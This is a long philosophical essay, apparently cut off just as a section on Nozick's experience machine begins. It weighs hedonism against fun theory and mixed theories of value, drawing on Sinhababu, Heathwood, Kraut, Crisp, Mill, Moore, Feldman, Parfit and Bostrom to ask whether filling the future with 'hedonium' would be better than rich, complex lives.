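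One traditional objection is that "pleasure is good" seems to tell us something, whereas "pleasure is pleasant" does not. Rawlette replies that people use "good" in several senses. On her view, a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, and just as good as an equally strong pleasure in nursing an injured bird. But a disposition to enjoy torture is among the worst traits a person can have, because of its effects on everyone else, so we can sensibly deny that the torturer's pleasure is good overall. She thinks it would make no sense to say that pleasant feelings were bad in themselves in every way.

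Other philosophers think pain is bad only because we object to it. Rawlette disagrees. She cites patients who, after taking morphine or having certain brain operations, still feel the sensations of an injury but no longer feel that they are bad. She also describes the work of Paul Brand, a doctor who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's team tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a danger signal that is bad in itself. The story shows that pain moves people in a way that a neutral signal doesn't. But someone who thinks pain is bad because it moves us in this way could tell the same story.

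Critics have attacked the step from feeling to value. Love of All Wisdom's *Is pleasure the only intrinsic good* (2009) suggests that Sinhababu's account may be partly a tautology, since he identifies pleasure with "felt goodness" and then reports that it is good. People who hold that value is something over and above the natural world have always struggled to explain how anyone could detect it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that direct acquaintance with our feelings doesn't help them, because being acquainted with a feeling seems different from being acquainted with some further property of it. Sinhababu avoids this problem by saying that goodness is pleasure, as water is H₂O. But he admits that a person can know that water is present without being able to tell that H₂O is, so the identity alone doesn't show that introspection can find goodness.

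Even if introspection can show someone lying in a hot bath that it feels good, it can't show them that two such baths would be twice as good as one, or that the billionth identical bather would add as much value to the universe as the first. Hedonists who judge a future by its total pleasure have to assume both claims. Sinhababu says it is part of the concept of goodness that an outcome is better, other things equal, the more goodness it contains. That may be right, but a fun theorist will deny that an exact repetition always adds goodness.

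### Explaining the other goods away

So far the argument gives no reason to reject friendship or discovery as further goods. Sinhababu's reason for doubting them comes from moral disagreement:

1. People disagree widely about basic moral questions, and in each disagreement somebody is wrong.
2. So the ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs produce a great deal of error.
3. Where error is this common, we should keep only the beliefs that come from an unusually reliable source.
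4. Introspection is the only such source we know of in ethics, and it tells us only that pleasure is good and pain is bad.
5. Therefore we should keep those two beliefs and whatever follows from them, and give up the rest.

Sinhababu's most vivid example of misleading moral feeling is a scene from the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks the killings worth avenging, and they are a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu adds that many societies have thought it right to exterminate their neighbours. He argues that anyone horrified by this must conclude that sincere moral feeling often misleads people. Since our own feelings come from the same kind of mind, we should trust them less, including when we recoil from hedonium.

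The first premise assumes that moral questions have objective answers. If what is good for people depends on what they want, two people can value different things without either being mistaken. Sinhababu sets such views aside without trying to refute them, including some of those that fit best with fun theory. His examples also mostly concern whom we may harm. Societies that disagreed violently about slavery may still have agreed that having friends is good. He replies that agreement can have an unreliable cause too. For example, parents' control over their children's moral education might explain why people everywhere believe that children should support elderly parents.

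Sinhababu's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. *Naturalistic Arguments* defines the reliability of a process as the share of its beliefs that are true. If we know nothing else about a belief, we should give it that probability. If our belief that friendship is good in itself comes from a process that is only 30 percent reliable, there is still a 30 percent chance that the belief is true. If friendship would then add 100 units of value to a future, it adds 30 units on average, and someone deciding what to do with a galaxy should count them. Sinhababu himself says that hedonists should doubt other goods rather than deny them. His argument gives us a reason to be surer of pleasure than of anything else, but it doesn't justify treating everything else as worthless.

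Hedonists have more specific explanations of why people believe in other goods. Chris Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* (2013) gives great art as an example of mistaking a reliable means for an end. Great art may seem good in itself because it pleases us whenever we pay attention to it. We may also confuse a life that is admirable with one that is good for the person living it. Natural selection may also have favoured people who believed in goods besides pleasure, since someone who openly valued friends only for the pleasure they brought would probably lose them and a good deal of help in hard times.

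Yudkowsky also traces our many desires to evolution, but he doesn't think this is a reason to drop them. The hedonist thinks it is, at least when evolution would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick's ethics in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), apply the same kind of reasoning to whose good counts. They argue that evolution easily explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why we believe that everyone's good matters equally, a belief they attribute to reason. If they are right, counting everyone's pleasure equally, as the hedonistic total does, has a more trustworthy source than ordinary partiality. They need a separate argument that the good to be summed is pleasure, a view they share with Sidgwick.

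### Would reflection keep our many values?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, has challenged Yudkowsky without assuming that morality is objective. If our real values are the ones we would endorse after thinking as carefully as we could, evolution explains why we now appear to have many values, but not how many of them we would keep. Some may be only habits of behaviour, which we would discard once we understood them.

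Wei Dai gets bored, but he sees no clear reason to turn that feeling into a preference about the future, and he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asks himself why he dislikes the thought of people enjoying one thing forever, he finds an aversion to anything that looks too easy. He can think of little that would explain this aversion except a wish to seem like the sort of person who enjoys a challenge, and he doesn't want to base the future of the world on that wish.

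One reply, which resembles Arbital's argument about strings of bytes, is that the human brain holds so much untidy detail that it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of it reduced to one short principle. But this reply works only if the untidy detail matters, and some of it plainly doesn't. People with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random, for example, but nobody infers that they value random cursing.

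A better reply is that many of our values give us reasons to preserve them. Someone who loves their children will be reluctant to reflect in a way that might end that love, and someone who wants varied experiences has a reason to keep wanting them. But the outcome of reflection then depends on the values a person starts with. Two thoughtful people could end up with very different values because one guarded against simplifying them while the other welcomed it. Wei Dai can accept this, because he needs only the possibility that some people's values would turn out to be simple, and Yudkowsky's evolutionary story doesn't rule that out.

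The same challenge applies to hedonism. Animals that found food, warmth and sex compelling left more offspring, so evolution would have made pleasure seem worth pursuing whether or not it really was. On reflection, a person might see the pull of pleasure as just another evolved mechanism. Sinhababu replies that creatures need to know what they are experiencing to learn about their surroundings, so natural selection made introspection accurate. He says the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that accuracy.

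This is convincing for beliefs such as that a sound is loud or that a pain is getting worse, because mistakes about them would make an animal less likely to survive. It is much less convincing for beliefs about value, because an animal that correctly noticed a pleasant taste but wrongly took it to be good in itself would have survived just as well as one that was right. We also have no independent way to check whether pleasure is good, as other astronomers had when they could check Galileo's report of Jupiter's moons with their own instruments. The hedonist can point out that people agree that agony is bad far more than they agree about anything on Frankena's list, but Sinhababu has already argued that agreement can have an unreliable cause.

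### One good behind many

Hedonists also claim that a single good can explain all the apparent ones:

1. The things on fun theory's list usually bring pleasure, and they don't seem to benefit anyone who takes no pleasure in them.
2. So pleasure alone can explain why they benefit people.
3. If two theories explain the cases equally well, we should prefer the simpler one.
4. Therefore we should believe that only pleasure is good in itself.

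To see the appeal of the first premise, we can imagine a woman who has friends, knowledge and achievements but is, in the words of Heathwood's entry, "just utterly unimpressed by them". It is hard to believe that they make her any better off. Philosophers sometimes express this by saying that whatever benefits a person must resonate with them in some way.

The hedonist can then explain the items on fun theory's list in terms of pleasure. Challenge is good because people enjoy making progress on problems they can only just solve. Novelty is good because a pleasure fades as we repeat it. Friends amuse and comfort us. Creatures with bodies like ours feel dull in a windowless office, and they feel helpless when someone else runs their lives. Lasting consequences let us enjoy a success again in memory, and surprises give us something to look forward to. If we became cleverer too fast, we might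 lose our friends and become disoriented. Contact with reality matters because false friends let us down and false discoveries fail when we rely on them. Even the advice to care about things outside ourselves has a hedonist explanation, since some people enjoy life most when they aren't aiming at enjoyment.

A hedonist regards all of these as means, so how much they matter depends on the mind in question. Suppose that an activity gives someone 10 units of pleasure the first time, and 20 percent less each time they repeat it. Doing it ten times yields

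$$10\,(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots+0.8^9)\approx 44.6$$

units. Ten new activities, each giving 10 units, would yield 100, so variety more than doubles the pleasure. But if engineers redesigned the person so that pleasure never faded, ten repetitions would also yield 100, and variety would add nothing. In the same way, a mind that didn't get lonely would not need friends, and a mind that felt no satisfaction in solving problems would not need problems. By this reasoning, fun theory is a good manual for pleasing creatures like us and has no authority over creatures built differently.

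In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, first published online in 1995, the British philosopher David Pearce proposes using genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with gradients of bliss. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their low points would be wonderful by present standards. A dip in bliss would warn them that something had gone wrong and give them a reason to fix it, as pain does now. They could therefore go on thinking, loving and pursuing their projects, unlike the minds in hedonium.

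Pearce's future could include much of what fun theory recommends, but maximizing total pleasure would favor that future only under certain conditions. On an illustrative scale, present lives might range from −10 to 10 and the lives of Pearce's people from 70 to 100, with an average of 85. A mind held steadily at 100 would then add 15 more units of pleasure per hour than the average mind in Pearce's future. The dips add to the total only while a mind has to learn how things are going and respond. If steady bliss is possible, a civilization that cared only about the total could keep some minds of Pearce's kind to maintain the machinery and hold the rest at 100. Someone who would still prefer Pearce's future must value something besides the amount of pleasure.

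Simplicity supports hedonism less than it may seem to. In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Joe Nelson (2020) argues for hedonism partly because it is simple, but he treats simplicity only as a tiebreaker, so he first has to show that hedonism does as well as its rivals in every other respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the claim that pleasure is our only motive. A theory can unify its subject and still be implausible, and we could just as easily unify human motivation by saying that people always seek to survive, or always seek to improve themselves.

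The first premise also has a gap. The example of the unimpressed woman is another removal case, so it shows at most that enjoyment is necessary. A real friendship might still do a person more good than an equally pleasant imitation.

We also can't learn much from her case about what makes a whole universe better. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two universes with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Most people think the first is better. Heathwood's entry points out that the hedonist can't appeal to resonance here, because nothing could resonate with a universe. So a person could accept that only pleasure is good for someone and still care how pleasure is distributed in a future.

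### Does pleasure need an object?

How simple a blissful mind could be depends on what pleasure is. Suppose Nadia gets into a hot bath after walking all day. She feels the warmth and pressure of the water, and she is enjoying herself. The main theories of pleasure disagree about what makes this experience pleasant, and so about what an engineer would have to preserve to fill a galaxy with pleasure.

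On Sinhababu's view, Nadia's experience has a hedonic tone, the same one she would feel if she won a game or saw a friend succeed. The warmth, the water and the memory of the walk accompany the tone but are not part of it. If the engineer could keep the tone and remove everything else, the result would be just as good. This theory best suits hedonium, because a feeling of this kind would not have to be about anything.

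Even so, the engineer might not be able to remove everything. Sinhababu compares hedonic tone to brightness, which lemons and a sunny sky have in common. But nobody sees brightness without seeing something bright, and perhaps nobody can feel good without feeling some particular thing. Torbjörn Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow hedonism*, says that pleasure belongs to a person's total experience at a time, which puts them at a certain hedonic level. He describes feeling miserable as he holds an unconscious child who has been hit by a car. Later that day he hears that she isn't badly hurt, gives a successful lecture, has dinner with his wife and falls asleep with a sense of intense well-being. His level changes as his whole situation changes, and the lecture and the dinner don't have to share a sensation. On this view the engineer should look for the simplest total experience that has a high level.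 Tännsjö offers no positive argument in that paper that only pleasure is good, but his account fits the quantity *h* in the hedonistic total well.

Fred Feldman, who defends a different kind of hedonism, and others find no feeling common to all pleasures. Rawlette responds by citing research in which people rated very different physical and mental pleasures and displeasures on one scale, then tended to choose whatever gave the highest sum. This is good evidence for a common scale, but the scale could measure how much people like or want their experiences rather than a feeling they all share.

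Feldman takes pleasure to be an attitude. Nadia's bath is pleasant because she is pleased about the warmth she feels. The engineer must therefore keep a mind that can be aware of the warmth and take pleasure in it. This restores some content to the experience, but very little, because the theory allows Nadia to be pleased about the same warmth forever. Feldman also doesn't think this attitude must feel like anything. If a mind could be pleased without feeling anything, his hedonism would no longer imply that only experience counts.

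Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, explains pleasant sensations in terms of wanting. The warmth of the bath is pleasant because Nadia, while she feels it, wants to be feeling it for its own sake. The words "for its own sake" exclude cases such as cleaning a fresh cut with alcohol. You may want to feel the sting because it tells you that the alcohol is working, but you don't want it for its own sake, and it isn't pleasant. Heathwood's theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting to have an experience is the opposite of wanting not to have it. If pleasure and pain were just two feelings, it would be hard to see what made them opposites, just as a note on a piano and a different note on a banjo are only two different sounds.

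To copy Nadia's pleasure on this theory, the engineer needs a sensation and a mind that wants it. That is far less than a rich life, but it may exclude the simplest minds. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates describes a life of pleasure without memory, anticipation or awareness of present pleasure, and calls it the life of an oyster. If pleasure is only a tone, such a creature might have a great deal of it. On Heathwood's theory, it has pleasure only if it can want what it is feeling, and it is hard to see how it could want a feeling it is entirely unaware of.

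The arguments from introspection and from resonance favour different theories of pleasure, so it is hard for a hedonist to rely on both. Introspection is supposed to reveal a quality that belongs to the experience itself. On Heathwood's theory, the bath is pleasant because of Nadia's attitude towards the warmth, so attending to the warmth alone would not reveal anything good. Sinhababu can reply that felt tones also exist, whatever we decide to call pleasure. But the argument from resonance works better on the attitude theories. If pleasure is just a feeling, we can imagine someone who has it and is as unmoved by it as the unimpressed woman was by her friends.

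Heathwood also accepts the consequence that one form of hedonism is a version of the theory that value depends on desire. If the warmth is good for Nadia because she wants it, a hedonist has to explain why a real friend or a real discovery isn't also good for her because she wants it.

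## Views that count pleasure and something more

Most philosophers who reject hedonism still think that pleasure is good. They add that friendship, knowledge, beauty or achievement is good too, or that such things affect how much a pleasure is worth. On a mixed view like this, whether hedonium would be better than rich lives depends on how pleasure combines with the other goods.

Let $P$ be the pleasure in a life minus its pain, and let $C$ be a score for the life's complexity, meaning how much challenge, novelty, friendship and discovery it contains. Three simple rules for comparing lives give very different results:

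- *Addition*: $V = P + wC$, where $V$ is the value of the life and $w$ is the weight of complexity relative to pleasure.
- *Multiplication*: $V = P \times C$, so a life that scores zero on either count is worth nothing.
- *Priority*: the life with the higher $C$ is better, and $P$ matters only when two lives have the same $C$.

Here are four invented lives, with $w$ set at 8:

| Life | $P$ | $C$ | Addition | Multiplication | Rank under priority |
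|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich life | 40 | 10 | 120 | 400 | 1 |
| Simple bliss | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Simple bliss, ten times as long | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| The same long bliss with a little complexity | 1,000 | 1 | 1,008 | 1,000 | 2 |

Under addition, the rich life is better than simple bliss at this weight, though it would be worse at any weight below 6. If the bliss lasts ten times as long, the rich life is better only at weights above 96, and this threshold rises as the bliss gets longer.

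If value is pleasure multiplied by complexity, bliss with no complexity is worthless however long it lasts. But if its complexity rises from 0 to 1, bliss that lasts long enough is worth more than a rich life. A civilization that followed this rule could give every blissful mind one easy puzzle and otherwise make hedonium as planned. Only a view that gives complexity priority over pleasure ranks the rich life above any amount of bliss.

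Multiplication and priority both give results about pain that are hard to accept. Suppose a mind with no complexity is in agony, at $P=-1{,}000$. Multiplication gives its agony a value of zero, so nobody would have a reason to stop it. Priority ranks a complex life of equal agony above a simple life, however happy. Anyone who finds these results absurd needs a different rule for pain, and must then explain why simplicity removes the value of pleasure but not the badness of pain.

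### McTaggart's oyster

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature with an "oyster-like" life. It has very little consciousness and, at any moment, only slightly more pleasure than pain. He compared it with a human who lives for a million years and has knowledge, virtue, love and a great deal of pleasure. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, explains McTaggart's claim that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better.

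Hedonists who measure pleasure by intensity and duration have to agree with McTaggart that a long enough oyster life would be better than a human life. But McTaggart was not a hedonist, and Heathwood points out that the oyster is a problem for everybody, because any plausible theory gives some value to pleasant sensations. Suppose a ninety-year human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year, and its other goods are worth ten times as much as its pleasure. By addition, the whole life is worth 990,000 units. An oyster that gains one unit a year will exceed that total after 990,000 years. If values are added this way, counting friendship and knowledge as goods only increases how long the oyster must live for its life to be better.

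Kraut describes several ways to resist this conclusion. Perhaps the oyster's pleasures don't add up, because it has no idea of itself as something that lasts. It has one good today and another tomorrow, but never more good than it started with. Or perhaps it can get only a limited amount of good from such pleasures. They might stop benefiting it after some months or years, or each year might benefit it less than the last. If the first year were worth 1 and every later year half as much as the one before, the oyster's total would stay below 2 even if it lived forever.

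These replies may work for one long life, but they are much less useful against hedonium. An engineer could make a million oysters that live for a year each, and each would get the valuable first year. To stop the total from growing, we would have to say that pleasure also loses value when it is repeated in different minds. A person comparing two futures can also add up the oysters' pleasures, even if an oyster can't add up its own.

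Kraut himself prefers a form of priority, in which some goods are of a higher order than others and enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. In the same way, a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. Kraut thinks this needs no further explanation. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste and the great goods of human life are like, and he judges that no amount of the first could match enough of the second.

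Kraut asks for a *sufficient* amount, which avoids one absurdity of the strict rule, under which a tiny increase in complexity would justify giving up all the pleasure in the world. But his argument relies on the kind of reaction that Sinhababu tells us to distrust, and on the oyster's pleasure being bland. Hedonium's pleasure would not be bland, and nobody can compare it with human life from experience.

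### Mill's higher pleasures

Roger Crisp, a philosopher at Oxford, made the choice more vivid with a thought experiment that he retells in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will be successful, popular and cheerful, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel roughly what a person feels when floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

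Jeremy Bentham thought that the source of a pleasure made no difference to its value, so push-pin, a children's game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Critics called this a doctrine fit only for swine. John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings are worth more, as pleasures, than those of mere sensation. Mill would decide which of two pleasures is higher by asking people who know both. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, he held that it is far superior in quality.

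Mill's test doesn't settle whether to accept the angel's offer, because it covers only amounts of pleasure that humans can experience. His judges refuse to exchange the higher pleasure for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". Humans can't experience a million years in a warm bath, let alone hedonium. Nobody has experienced both a composer's pleasures and the strongest possible simple bliss, so nobody is competent to judge between them.

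Mill's view also faces a well-known dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, quality reduces to quantity. If they are better because they are nobler, then nobility is a good in its own right and Mill has abandoned hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Mill's best reply is that pleasures come in fundamentally different kinds, and that some of those differences themselves add value. This reply would fail if all pleasure were a single hedonic tone, because the pleasures of Haydn and the oyster would then differ only in strength.

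Crisp tries to keep Mill's conclusion without adding any good except enjoyment. He imagines a woman who has enjoyed a cold lemonade on a hot day and has just read *Pride and Prejudice*. She says that she could never enjoy the lemonade as much as the novel, however long the drink lasted, and cites the novel's wit, syntax and characters as the reason. Crisp argues that these qualities explain why she enjoys the novel so much more, but that only the enjoyment is good for her. A hedonist could therefore accept that no amount of lemonade would compensate her for losing the novel.

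But Crisp then has the angel offer to change your desires, so that throughout your life as an oyster you would want its pleasures far more strongly than you have ever wanted Haydn's. On the theory of pleasure Crisp is using, stronger desire for an experience means more enjoyment. He concludes that the hedonist has to accept that the oyster's life would now be better for you. His version of Mill therefore favors Haydn's life only when the judges have tastes like ours. Changed desires are the case that matters most for hedonium, because anyone who builds a mind from scratch can choose what it wants.

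Some readers of Mill deny that he gave higher pleasures absolute priority. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that quality and quantity are separate features that we can trade against each other, as we might accept a slightly worse wine to get more of it. Beaumont, in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, describes a common reading on which a pleasure's value depends on its quality, intensity and duration together, and a life's value comes from combining its pleasures and pains. This seems closer to how people choose, since few of us would give up every comfort to read slightly more Austen.

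Saunders thinks that his reading also lets Mill answer the case of Haydn and the oyster, but it can't do so with a fixed rate of exchange. If an hour of composing is worth a thousand hours in the bath, the angel can match Haydn's life by offering a thousand hours in the bath for every hour he composed. Mill would need a rate that steadily worsens as the hours in the bath add up, or a point beyond which more hours stop helping.

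### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may be very different from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that bare consciousness and a beautiful object that nobody perceives each have little or no value, but that a person's awareness of the beautiful object can be very valuable. In his view, pleasure may likewise be an essential part of many great goods and still be worth little by itself.

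Suppose that hearing a quartet without enjoying it is worth 1, the same amount of pleasure without any music is worth 1, and enjoying the quartet is worth 20. Then 18 of those 20 units come from the combination. Multiplication is the extreme case, in which the parts are worth nothing separately. Moore's principle allows that case but doesn't require it. This matters because if the pleasure alone is worth 1, then 21 times as much of it is better than one enjoyed quartet, and a civilization with the resources of a galaxy can produce far more than that. So someone who agrees with Moore that pleasure alone has a little value still needs to explain why a vast amount of it has only a little.

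Crisp asks why, if appreciating Austen can add to the value of enjoying her, appreciation can't also benefit someone who doesn't enjoy it. He thinks this question leads us back to the view that all the value comes from enjoyment. But the reply to Sidgwick applies here too, since something worthless without enjoyment may still make the enjoyment more valuable.

Kraut defends a related view, which he calls experientialism. He thinks that everything good for us is part of our experience, but that pleasure is only one of the parts that make an experience good. He imagines that we are excited about hearing an orchestra with a unique sound, and someone offers us the pleasure of the concert without the sound. He thinks we would be deeply disappointed. Kraut also argues that even if every good experience had to contain pleasure, it would not follow that pleasure was what made it good, just as a dinner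 that always needs spices doesn't owe all its flavour to them.

Kraut's richer example is a man in front of a painting that astonishes him. The man wonders what the figures are doing, notices the colours, feels several emotions, and moves to see it from another angle because he isn't sure he has understood it. Kraut thinks the value of this experience depends on all these elements as they blend and modify one another. Memory and expectation also add to it. Even frustration and sadness can deepen a life when they form part of a larger whole, as when someone overcomes an obstacle that frightened them.

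This view includes much of the complex content that fun theory requires, while keeping the hedonist claim that nothing outside experience is good for anybody. A hedonist can reply that we miss the sound of the orchestra simply because it is what we were going to enjoy. But the person in Kraut's case would get the same pleasure without the sound. If they have good reason to be disappointed, they wanted more from the experience than pleasure.

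The greatest weakness of Moore's principle of organic unities is that it gives no rule for which combinations have extra value, so it allows almost any answer. We have to judge each whole by considering it. A fun theorist may find great value in the combination of joy and real discovery. An enthusiast for hedonium could equally claim that a galaxy of minds in perfect, identical bliss is worth more than all its moments added together, and neither could use the principle to show that the other is wrong.

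### Pleasures that deserve to count for more

Fred Feldman's adjusted forms of hedonism are more definite. Because he takes pleasure to be an attitude towards something, he can let its value depend on what the person is pleased about. On *truth-adjusted* hedonism, a pleasure's value depends partly on whether its object is true. On *desert-adjusted* hedonism, it depends on how far the object deserves to please us. A simple version of the rule is

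$$V=\sum_i d_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the amount of one pleasure and $d_i$ is the adjustment for its object.

Moore compared a drunkard who delights in breaking crockery with a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. Suppose each feels 10 units of pleasure. Bentham would count the two pleasures equally. If we instead multiply the pleasure of breaking crockery by 0.1 and the pleasure of *Lear* by 2, the drunkard's pleasure is worth 1 and the playgoer's is worth 20. A multiplier of 0 can likewise give a sadist's pleasure no value.

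The value of hedonium depends greatly on which adjustment is used. Consider a mind that only takes delight in its own warmth. If it really is warm, the truth adjustment leaves its pleasure at full value, while discounting the pleasure a far more sophisticated mind takes in something false. Adjusting for desert seems a better way to discount hedonium, since warmth is presumably less worthy of delight than *Lear* is. But with the adjustments above, the warm minds' pleasure would still be worth more than the playgoers' once there was more than twenty times as much of it. To rule that out, Feldman's adjustment for warmth would have to be exactly zero, and then a baby's delight in a warm bath would be worth nothing either.

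Philosophers dispute whether these theories are still forms of hedonism. They assign value only to pleasure, but adjusting that value requires an account of what deserves to please us. If the account names beauty, knowledge and friendship, it brings much of Frankena's list back into the theory. This may not be an objection to the theory, but simplicity is then no longer a reason to prefer it.

### Muzak and potatoes

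The cases so far mostly concern how good a life is for the one who lives it. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2004) asks a similar question about whole populations. He imagines a world Z, where an enormous number of people have lives only just worth living. Nobody suffers, but all they have is potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded music that shops play. If there are enough of these people, Z contains more happiness than a world of ten billion people with wonderful lives. Parfit compares Z to a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop of milk but together hold more than a few full bottles. He uses the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that some world like Z would be better.

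Replacing happiness with "whatever makes life worth living" doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Z, the huge population whose lives are barely worth living, can also have the larger total of that. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends total views by arguing that some instances of the conclusion are not repugnant, and that any real faults in such a view can be corrected without giving up the total. Parfit himself looked for an answer that rejects the total.

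Parfit begins with a choice between two futures for one person. The first is a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and the second is a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. If every drab day adds the same small amount of value, the eternity must eventually contain more value than the century. Parfit still thinks the century would be better for him, and that no amount of what the eternity offers could be as good.

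When comparing populations, Parfit needs a claim about more than individual benefit, because one of his arguments leads by small steps from a splendid world to Z. In some steps, the best-off people lose a little while an equally large and much worse-off group gains far more. It seems monstrous to reject such a change because the best-off people matter most. Parfit suggests that we might instead object to what disappears along the way. We might lose Mozart's music in one step, Haydn's in the next, and Venice and Verona in later ones. On the view he calls Perfectionism, a change that destroys one of the best things in life is for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects.

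Parfit doesn't claim much for this view, and says it seems "crazy" to him at times. He considers it only for worlds without great suffering, because it would be wrong to rank preventing such suffering below preserving great art. The view also seems silly near the bottom of the scale, since nobody should refuse a large benefit to the poor just to keep a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* from being replaced by a slightly worse one.

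His other objection is harder to dismiss. The quality of music varies fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak. Suppose that two hours of slightly worse music always make up for losing one hour of slightly better music. After twenty such steps, about a million hours of rather poor music, or 120 years of continuous listening, would make up for losing one hour of Mozart. To avoid this conclusion, Parfit has to claim that at some step, such as the one from Mozart to Haydn, no number of hours of the worse music would make up for losing an hour of the better. He admits that most people would not choose that way for themselves.

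Parfit's example is also weaker evidence about hedonium than it may seem. Life in Z is drab but hedonium is intensely pleasant, so someone could recoil from Z only because life there feels so dull. Parfit discusses a closer parallel, Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets far more happiness from resources than anyone else does. He objects that we can't imagine, even dimly, a life millions of times as much worth living as ours, and that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. If he is right, our reactions to extremely intense hedonium are also poor evidence, whether they favour it or not.

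Perfectionism might even allow a future consisting mostly of hedonium. Parfit says he would no longer think a larger and worse-off population worse if its people heard good music less often but the music was better. He wants to avoid the loss of the best things. A civilization could prevent that by keeping one planet of musicians and converting the rest into hedonium.

### Happy lives

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for discussing how to do the most good), argues that hedonism is wrong to count pleasure instead of happy lives. According to the post, maximizing pleasure is only a proxy for creating happy lives. The proxy works well at present because everything that feels pleasure also has a life, usually one with memories and plans, so adding pleasure to the world requires making somebody's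 life go better.

Advanced technology could separate the two. A computer could simulate the mind of a man about to propose to his girlfriend, let him hear her say yes, and repeat that moment again and again. This would probably produce pleasure more efficiently than simulating the whole relationship. The most efficient method might be to repeat one excitable butterfly's experience of sipping nectar from a marigold. Even if the simulated beings had lives rather than repeated moments, they might live alone like Robinson Crusoe, because beings who interact need complicated ideas of one another. The post's author would not want a universe full of any of these.

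A hedonist could answer that the danger isn't real, since pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require something like a human life. The post replies with an analogy. Suppose someone says that a country's GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that GDP wouldn't be worth maximizing if it stopped rising with people's welfare. That person really cares about welfare, even if the two always rise together. Similarly, a hedonist who would refuse to maximize pleasure without human-like lives doesn't fundamentally value pleasure.

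This is a good argument against anyone who makes that admission. A consistent hedonist won't make it, and will accept the butterfly if it is the best source of pleasure. The post calls this position conceivable but absurd, which is not an argument against it. More usefully, the post demands that such hedonists stop picturing friends, art and long careers when they describe the best future. Its example is Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which seems to treat maximizing total well-being as the same aim as maximizing the number of worthwhile lives.

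We can write the alternative as $V=P\times L$, where $L$ is 1 if the pleasure belongs to something reasonably like a human life and 0 if it doesn't. This excludes the looped proposal, but once $L$ is 1, further complexity adds value only by adding pleasure. The people who spend their days swimming and lying in the sun would do as well as equally happy composers. There would also be a strong incentive to find the simplest thing that counts as a life. For example, it is unclear whether it would be enough to give the man sixty years of memories and reset him every evening.

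The post acknowledges two problems with counting pleasure only when it is part of a life. First, there must be some reason for this requirement, and that reason may reveal a good other than pleasure. Second, if having a life requires beliefs and desires, the pleasures of some animals may no longer count. Their pains would not count either, unless a separate rule covered pain.

### Layers of value in a solved world

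Bostrom has since considered in much more detail what people would do if pleasure were easy to produce. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines a "solved world" in which nobody needs to work and technology can alter human nature at will. He offers what he calls five rings of defence to show that life there need not be empty.

The innermost ring is hedonic valence, or how good experience feels. The second is the texture of experience, meaning what the good feeling accompanies, such as beauty or deep understanding. A person's mind could be improved so that they appreciated nature or quantum physics in ways we can't. The third ring is activity that people do for its own sake, and the fourth is artificial purpose. Nobody needs to climb Everest, as an article in The Independent about the book points out, but people still find meaning in it. The outermost ring is sociocultural entanglement, meaning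 the ties and traditions that give people reasons to do things themselves. If you want to give someone you love a gift you made yourself, a better one made by a machine is no substitute.

A hedonist can welcome all five layers as sources of pleasure, but hedonium keeps only the innermost. Whether that loss matters depends on how the layers combine, and the image of rings fits adding their values better than multiplying them. If artificial purposes turned out to be worthless, a person could still have beauty and friends, and without those, joy. In Bostrom's utopia one person can enjoy every layer at once, so most of the choices in this section arise instead for whoever has to decide how much matter to use for the outer layers when the same matter could produce more of the innermost one.

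## Does pleasure count if it is about nothing real?

Advanced technology could fake all of Bostrom's outer layers. You might feel the wind on top of Everest, or watch someone you love unwrap a present you had made, though none of it was real. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could do this, and for decades most philosophers thought the example refuted hedonism.

### Nozick's machine

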